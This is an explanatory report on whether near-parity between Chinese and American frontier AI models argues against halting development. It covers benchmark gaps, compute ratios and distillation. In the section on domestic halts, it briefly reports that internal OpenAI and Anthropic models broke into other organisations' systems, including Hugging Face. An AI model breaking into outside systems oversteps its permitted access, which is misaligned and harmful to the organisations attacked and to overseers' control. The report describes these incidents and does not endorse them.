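# US–China parity in frontier AI and the case against halting development

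## What does the parity argument claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

The parity argument is that the United States should not stop developing more powerful artificial intelligence, because Chinese models have come close to the best American ones. If the United States stopped now, the argument goes, China would continue and take the lead. The leader in AI may gain a lasting military and economic advantage, so no American government could accept that outcome. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a brief version of this argument in September 2026, when he told reporters there could be no moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

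The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law scholar Peter Salib set out a fuller version of the argument in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) in order to attack it. In their reconstruction, the reasoning began with R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that matched recent American models such as OpenAI's o1. R1 seemed to show that China could at least catch up with the United States. On this reasoning, whichever country first builds AI smarter than humans will dominate the world order, possibly forever. The other country will at best live under that dominance and at worst lose a one-sided war. The United States must therefore win, which it cannot do without racing.

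### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Regulators need a more precise definition, and the usual proposal is to base it on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. In *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the example of a ban on models that use more training compute than OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient in developing frontier models.

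A halt here means that developers stop training models more capable than those that exist, while existing models stay in use. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a broader halt, a worldwide moratorium that would also cover the deployment of dangerous systems and might last decades. A halt is unilateral if one country stops while others carry on, and mutual if the United States and China both stop on terms that each can check.

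Pacing is milder than halting because development continues, but more slowly than it could. The word spread in July 2026 with "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026), but did not define those tools.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Chinese companies often publish their models this way, while the leading American laboratories keep their best ones closed. The difference matters for a halt because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

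Parity means that the gap between the best American and Chinese models is too small to give the leader a reliable advantage. A claim of parity has to specify what is being compared, because two countries can be level in one thing and far apart in another. The think tank CEPA describes American and Chinese models as closing in on parity, but adds that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei can produce only a fraction of the advanced chips that American fabs can. It concludes that compute will probably decide the contest. The claim that "China has caught up" may therefore be true of its current models even if it lacks the chips to keep up with the next ones.

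### The four premises

The argument is strongest when a lead is treated as time the leader can use for a pause. In the 2023 debate, some participants favoured what Alexander calls a surgical pause, in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and uses its whole lead for safety research. If the West is two years ahead of China, Alexander reasons, it can stop for 1.9999 years and still finish first. The plan had an obvious weakness even then, because people might not know how large the lead was or when AI was about to become dangerous. A small lead makes that weakness much worse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has put the American lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported in December that Anthropic's chief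 executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. On those figures, a unilateral halt would use up the entire lead and still give researchers much less time than Amodei hopes for.

If American developers alone slowed down instead of halting, they would still lose their lead, but more gradually. If they went at half speed and Chinese developers kept their old pace, a six-month lead would last a year.

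For the argument to rule out a halt, four things have to be true:

1. The gap between the best American and Chinese models is small.
2. If the United States stopped and China did not, China would soon overtake it.
3. Falling behind China would be worse for the United States than the risks of carrying on.
4. No mutual halt is available, either because China would not agree to one or because neither side could check that the other was keeping to it.

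A small gap does not by itself mean that China would soon overtake the United States, though people often treat the two claims as one. A follower may stay close because it learns from the leader, in which case it slows down when the leader does. *America First*, a Substack essay written just after the release of Kimi K3, applies this reasoning to China. American officials and companies accuse Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The essay argues that if Chinese progress does depend heavily on American models, slowing American development might slow the whole world, even without a treaty. It calls this speculation, and grants that Chinese teams have invented techniques that American laboratories now use. To help settle the matter, it proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model's ability derives from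 American models already released to the public. The argument has some force against American officials in particular, because those who insist that China merely copies have less reason to fear that it would race ahead with nothing left to copy.

The third premise compares two dangers, and it involves a value judgement as well as a forecast. Anthropic makes the value judgement openly when it writes that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI. Someone can share that view and still reject the premise if the chance of losing control of the technology is high enough, because a country gains nothing by being the first to lose control of it.

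### Stopping alone and stopping together

The United States can continue development, stop alone, or stop together with China. Suppose that the gap is small, that China would soon overtake the United States if it stopped alone, and that this would be worse than continuing. Then continuing is better than stopping alone. These premises don't show that continuing is better than stopping together, because China would not overtake the United States during a mutual halt. To rule out every halt, the argument also needs the fourth premise.

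Barnett and Scher make the same distinction. They write that a domestic pause may be enough in the short term if the American lead is large, but that the pause has to include China if the lead is small or nonexistent. They treat parity as a reason to change who must join a halt, not as a reason to give up on one.

Bessent's version includes the missing premise, that China would not pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on September 8, 2026, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank observes that this objection rests on China's refusal to cooperate. Chinese cooperation might therefore remove the objection, though Washington might still decline to pause. Johnson does not specify whose moratorium is at issue. Johnson also said that AI companies should slow down if they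 want to, which is odd because a voluntary American slowdown would give up the same edge as a compulsory one.

Alexander satirised this confusion in a dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a bilateral, enforceable pause with China, and the opponent replies that a unilateral pause would let China win. The supporter explains that the pause would be mutual, then asks whether the real objection is that China would refuse to sign, that it would sign and cheat, or that the world would lose the benefits of AI or the chatbots it already has. The supporter has an answer to each objection, such as mutual monitoring of data centres or agreed conditions for ending the pause, but the opponent replies each time that America must not pause unilaterally.

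The opponent in the dialogue is invented, so the dialogue can't show how common the mistake is, but its quotations are real. PauseAI, which Alexander calls the biggest activist group in the field, mainly asks for an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, writes that the aim is not for one's own country to stop alone and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, describes a sequence that starts with company leaders, moves to the United States and China, and then extends to the world. He says that America doesn't pause unilaterally at any step. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, wrote afterwards that he was most surprised by how misleading the terms were, and that many opponents were opposing something other than what supporters had in mind.

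Alexander's supporter exaggerates slightly in saying that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. Barnett and Scher discuss one as an opening move in which the United States would stop first, use its lead to negotiate, and show by what it gives up that it takes the danger seriously. They do not expect such a halt to be stable for long. The parity argument is relevant to this plan because a shorter lead leaves less time to negotiate.

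Some objections apply even to a mutual halt, and Alexander's account of the 2023 debate lists several. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI progress might jump suddenly when it ended. Safety researchers might lack advanced models to study. A temporary ban might become permanent. These may be good reasons not to halt, but they would be equally good if China were ten years behind, so they don't support the parity argument.

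### What cannot happen and what a government will not accept

"We can't pause" may mean that nobody is able to carry out a halt, or that a government is unwilling to accept the losses it would bring. There is little doubt that a short domestic halt is possible. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Center for American Progress reports that both companies paused training on their new models, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The US government has also used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks. Those controls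 restricted release rather than training, and all these stops were short.

Barnett and Scher deliberately distinguish the ability to halt dangerous AI work from the willingness to do so. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments halt such work worldwide. They ask governments to build it now, while admitting that the political will to use it does not exist.

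Parity affects a government's willingness to halt AI development rather than its ability to do so. An American data centre shuts down in the same way whether the nearest rival is three months or five years behind, but the gap changes how much the government thinks it is giving up. Willingness and ability are harder to separate in a mutual halt. China might be unwilling to sign, which is a political problem, or inspectors might be unable to find hidden training runs, which is a technical one. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a country has reason to hold back only when it can be fairly sure that its rival is held back too. Better inspection could therefore make a government willing to accept a halt it would otherwise refuse, even if the gap between the models stayed the same.

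### The rival argument

Others start from the same closeness and reach the opposite conclusion. Their argument also has four premises:

1. The gap between the best American and Chinese models is small.
2. Neither country can therefore count on winning a race.
3. Losing would be disastrous, and both countries face the same danger from AI that escapes human control, whoever builds it.
4. A mutual halt that each side can check is available.

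If all four hold, both countries do better by stopping together than by racing.

Goldstein and Salib use a ten-mile footrace to explain how closeness between rivals affects whether they should race. The winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles away, might sensibly run. Two runners who start side by side should call the race off if they can.

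Suppose a country wins the race with probability *p*, gains *W* if it wins, loses *L* if it loses, and keeps what it has if both sides stop. Racing is worth *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so stopping together is better whenever *L*/*W* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). A leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning will agree to stop only if losing would be more than 19 times as bad as winning would be good. At even odds, that threshold falls from 19 to 1 for both countries. Any harm the race would do to both winner and loser, such as a loss of control over AI, makes stopping even more attractive.

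Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US–China laboratory that would stay at the frontier, not a halt. Their reasoning supports a halt only with the added premise that continued development is too dangerous even when the two countries share it. They also consider the objection that each further step ahead in AI may be worth more than the last, because a better system can speed up work on its successor. They reply that near a tie the first steps are worth least, and that the other side can match them. This reply is weaker the sooner either government expects AI to start accelerating its own development, since a lead of a few weeks might then be enough. Bessent doubts that equality would help with bargaining at all. In May 2026 he said that America's lead was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful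 Models*).

Both arguments include the claims that the gap is small and that losing would be terrible. They directly contradict each other only on whether a mutual halt is possible, and a reader can accept most of both. Amodei opposes a unilateral American pause and thinks the chances of China joining a global one are "very low", but adds that "we should try".

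## How close are Chinese models to American ones?

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months. They are based mostly on the same few models, but differ because they use different tests and different ways of converting scores into months.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Alibaba released its first Qwen3 models in April and a stronger reasoning version in July. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on a model DeepSeek released in August. DeepSeek V4 Pro arrived in April 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai in June, and Kimi K3 on July 16.

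The research group Epoch AI rates many of these models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150 points. The table pairs five Chinese models with American models released at about the same time.

| Chinese model | ECI | American model | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.3 | OpenAI o3-mini (January 2025) | 141.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (July 2025) | 145.3 | OpenAI GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 4.7 |
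| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 145.1 | Google Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 154.0 | 8.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 151.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.2 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 155.5 | Anthropic Fable 5 (June 2026) | 160 | 4.5 |

The 2025 scores come from Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries, and the April 2026 scores come from its later comparison of open and closed models. The last row comes from a blog post, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), which estimates Kimi K3's score from early test results. Any of these scores could be off by two points or more, so R1 and o3-mini were effectively level. Chinese models then fell behind during 2025, because Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than Qwen3 had in July while American models kept improving. They narrowed the gap somewhat in 2026.

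On other tests Kimi K3 came even closer. It ranked third on benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat both at front-end coding on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the common view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported his view, and its headline put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

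Chinese companies then released only their faster and cheaper models for more than two months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns at the top, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Moonshot ended the lull on October 23 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks its score of 55 on the Intelligence Index fourth. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, pointed out that the score put the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis expected the release of the model's weights to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3.

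The gap was 3 points in late October and roughly quadrupled in six weeks. By December 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, now the leading American models.

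### Turning scores into months

The lag is the number of months between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap, because it measures how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is today. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. It is a forecast and may differ from the lag.

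Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can rank students who sat different exams by estimating each student's ability and each exam's difficulty together. Epoch treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise around that point. Each model gets the capability score that best predicts all its results.

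One advantage is that two models need not have taken the same tests. This matters because benchmarks age quickly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure several years of models will get the gap wrong.

The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November 2025. It was almost seven months behind OpenAI's o3, which had scored 146.8 in April. Less than two weeks later, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored nine points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking.

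Epoch AI reports a smaller gap for 2026, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Epoch compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, but Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also found a four-month gap for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

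If 8 points equal four months, the frontier was rising by 24 points a year. But Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. Epoch also compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. So the same difference in capability can be counted as four months, seven months or more than eight.

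The frontier moves in jumps, and during a jump a follower can be far behind in capability but only a few months behind in time. The best American score stayed near 150 from August to mid-November 2025, then releases from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI raised it to 157.7 by March 5, 2026. The blogger thezvi made the same point in July in *On Kimi K3*. He wrote that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", and put Kimi K3 at least four months behind and probably six.

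The choice of index affects the estimated lag even more than the method of converting scores into months. scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag in two ways on each of two indexes. On the ECI, K3 falls between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which makes it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Lines fitted through each country's best models give a lag of 6.1 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 is 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when compared with the nearest American models, and 2.9 months behind using the fitted lines.

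At the time, 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis weighting went to agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to complete a job, and to short coding problems. Kimi K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 therefore treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the better measure of general capability. The ECI seems more relevant to a debate about halting, because both sides worry about what the most capable models can do.

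### What a gap of 2.7 per cent means

The claim that the gap has vanished owes much to the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Stanford put the performance gap at 2.7 per cent and concluded that it had "effectively closed", a phrase that State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* repeats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported the Stanford finding alongside a very different estimate from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, who had just put the American lead at six to nine months.

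The percentage compares ratings on Arena. The site shows people two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It then rates the models much as chess federations rate players, with a version of the Elo system. In that system only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If the difference is *d* points, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

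Leading models have ratings of around 1,500, so a 2.7 per cent gap is about 40 points. According to the formula, a gap of that size means people prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's in 56 comparisons out of 100.

The 2.7 per cent gap depends on where the rating scale starts. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would be 1.6 per cent, even though no model or vote had changed. Any gap expressed as a percentage of a rating has this problem. That may include the figure of around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record", that the state newspaper China Daily reported in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

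A 56 to 44 split is still evidence that the two models are close, because it means people asking ordinary questions will often be about as happy with either. It is weak evidence about hard tasks, since two models that both answer easy questions well will split the vote on those questions however much they differ on harder ones.

That can hide a large gap, as CAISI's results show. CAISI also uses an Elo-type scale, but its points measure the odds that a model solves a task, and every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

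### Public benchmarks and held-out tests

From these scores CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method is a simpler relative of Epoch's. If a model has capability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

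DeepSeek's own results look much better. On the benchmarks that the company chose to publish, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's technical paper was more modest than its charts and conceded a lag of three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted. CAISI's scores suggest why the two sets of results disagree:

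| Benchmark | What it tests | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Mostly withheld | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 78% |
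| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 32% | 71% |

A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark, either deliberately or by accidentally training on its questions. That is much harder with PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. The large gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 fit the suspicion that public scores overstate how capable Chinese models are.

Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the widest gap is on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score there from a sample of the tasks). The mathematics and science tests have also become too easy. When both models get nearly everything right, their scores can't show a difference in ability, so a set of benchmarks with many such tests will make any two strong models look equal.

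CAISI is not a neutral judge, because it has the job of helping to secure American leadership in AI. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and in July it found a smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, from June 2026, as similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity the lag was only about four months.

GLM-5.2 had the same weakness as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's recent models. But on PortBench it scored 42 per cent, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.

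The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a narrowing gap. On 70 tests of specific hacking skills, the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 465* that the lag grows somewhat on longer tasks, in which a model has to work its way through a simulated network.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. These results also need careful reading because, as scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks test vision or agent tasks, and none tests hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents.

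The British and American institutes filled one of those gaps with their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models finished it six or seven times. The institutes also gave each model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models used about half of them to take full control of the target, and K3 did so with none.

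These preliminary results cover a single field, so they do not measure any overall lag for K3. The testers also switched off some safeguards on the American models to see their full ability. Still, the results show a large American advantage in one of the abilities that governments worry about most. They came a week after K3 had topped a leaderboard for web design.

### Models that the laboratories have not released

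Nearly all of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but the laboratories also have private ones. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July confirmed that both were running powerful models that the public could not use.

Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company announced it on April 7. scaling01 estimates its ECI at about 161. Fable 5, which scores about the same, reached the public in June. If the February version was already as good as the announced one, which is uncertain, Anthropic's staff had this level of capability three and a half months before its ordinary customers did.

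Chinese companies also finish their models some time before releasing them, so one shouldn't simply add three and a half months to the lag. The true lag differs from the public one only if one side waits longer. scaling01 thinks that American laboratories wait longer because they test more thoroughly for safety, and that this might add about a month.

Governments can also delay a model's release. In late June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios. When the government delays an American model, the gap between publicly available American and Chinese models shrinks even if no Chinese laboratory makes progress.

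scaling01 goes further and suggests that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best work. Had they released GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, the argument goes, nobody would have talked of catching up. What followed only partly bears this out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and within two months Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed it on the Artificial Analysis index. But that is the index that scaling01 trusts less, and the next American releases soon reopened the gap.

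The forward-looking gap is considerably longer than the lag. If the trend up to July continues, Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, with a plausible range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. March would be 11 months after Anthropic announced the model and more than a year after its staff began using it. On Moonshot's own trend, its models would reach that score in late December 2026.

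The latest forecasts point to a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Z.ai has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the launch may slip into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power abroad. Longer intervals alone would increase the measured lag, because the best Chinese model on the market would usually be older. The nine-month figure is a prediction about the effect of new American restrictions, and nobody has yet measured a gap of that size in Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro.

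### Level in use, behind in capability

The evidence supports parity in ordinary use but not in general capability. For everyday questions, web design and much routine programming, the best Chinese models have at times matched or beaten American ones, and they are often cheaper. The estimates that combine many kinds of test put Chinese models four to eight months behind in mid-2026, with the largest gaps in long hacking tasks, unfamiliar software work and advanced mathematics. Bessent's figure of three to six months is at the low end of that range. Outsiders know too little about the laboratories' internal models to claim parity or rule it out.

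A lag of about half a year is small enough to support the first premise of the parity argument, but too large to support the stronger claim that China has already caught up. It is also the lag when both countries are developing AI at full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that anyone considering a slowdown should instead ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, which depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown and how much comes from American chips and models.

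## How do Chinese laboratories stay close with far less computing power?

Chinese laboratories have perhaps a ninth of America's AI compute, yet their best models trail by only about half a year. They make up some of the difference with their own research and the rest with American methods, model outputs and chips. The mix affects how much an American halt would slow them, because a halt would cut off new American methods and outputs but not China's own research.

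### The compute gap

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. Other estimates are close. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. It places about 72 per cent of the compute in the United States and 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The estimate counts chips by location, so China's share excludes any that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares total processing power and puts the ratio at ten to one.

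China could not sustain even a tenth of the world's compute with chips from its own factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, so Epoch based its estimate on memory supply. It added up Huawei's stockpile, smuggled memory, Chinese-made memory and a slower substitute, and concluded that Huawei could build about 1.5 million chips. On paper, those chips would have the same processing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would match 23 million H100s.

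The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result using a different method. It assumes very high Huawei production, rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027, and still finds that Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the same percentages for 2026 and 2027, so its figures are probably not a separate estimate.

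The gap between individual companies is harder to estimate. Parrack says a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, but both are small compared with Alibaba.

A simple calculation shows why the short lag is surprising. Suppose that capability depends only on compute, and that compute grows by a factor *g* each year in both countries. If the leader has *R* times as much as the follower, the follower is behind by

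ln *R* / ln *g* years.

If compute triples every year, a ninefold gap means a lag of two years, and a 3.5-fold gap means about 14 months. Slower growth would make both lags longer. The measured lag is much shorter, so Chinese laboratories must be getting more out of their compute or have more of it than the official channels suggest, and both seem to be true.

### Research, talent and copied methods

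Chinese laboratories do a good deal of original work. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, which trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that China leads the world in AI publications and citations, and that it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The United States still produced more notable models in 2025, with 50 to China's 30.

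Chinese laboratories would have to innovate faster than American ones to offset a compute gap, and it is less clear that they do. Epoch AI doubts it. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to be efficient, but testing new ideas also takes chips, and AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments. American companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Anthropic calls the talent in Chinese laboratories world-class, but regards better algorithms as a multiplier of compute, not a replacement for it.

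Copying a method takes less computing power than inventing it. OpenAI disclosed few details about o1, the first reasoning model, but its release proved that such a model was possible. Several laboratories released their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

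Copying takes time, however. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. American laboratories can also copy Chinese methods, which is easy when a Chinese company publishes its model. Epoch therefore doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### What distillation transfers

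Distillation lets a laboratory transfer a "teacher" model's abilities to a "student" model without knowing how the teacher's developer built it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A team can reuse such a collection without querying the American model again.

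DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, and the results show how much of its capability they kept. The table gives some of the results Epoch AI collected.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (school mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
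| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's ability at school mathematics but did little better than guessing on the four-option science questions. A distilled model can therefore look strong on one test and weak on another, which may help explain why Chinese models do worse on CAISI's private tests than on public ones.

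Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distillation needs little data. About four billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But models also learn to reason by trial and error in practice environments, and a laboratory still has to build those environments and pay for the training. It also cannot distil a model that its developer keeps private.

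### Who says that Chinese laboratories distil American models?

American companies make most of the specific accusations. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained on Claude's outputs, and that Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect them. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. All three companies sell models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build rivals. The companies can see who uses their models, so they may well be right, but outsiders cannot easily check their account records. Their commercial interest is more a reason for caution about their claims of how much distillation matters than about their claims that it happens.

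Reuters offers more independent evidence. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba's researchers, for example, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents show that Chinese developers distil American models, but the published examples mostly concern small or specialised models and don't show how much distilling Claude contributed to a model such as Kimi K3.

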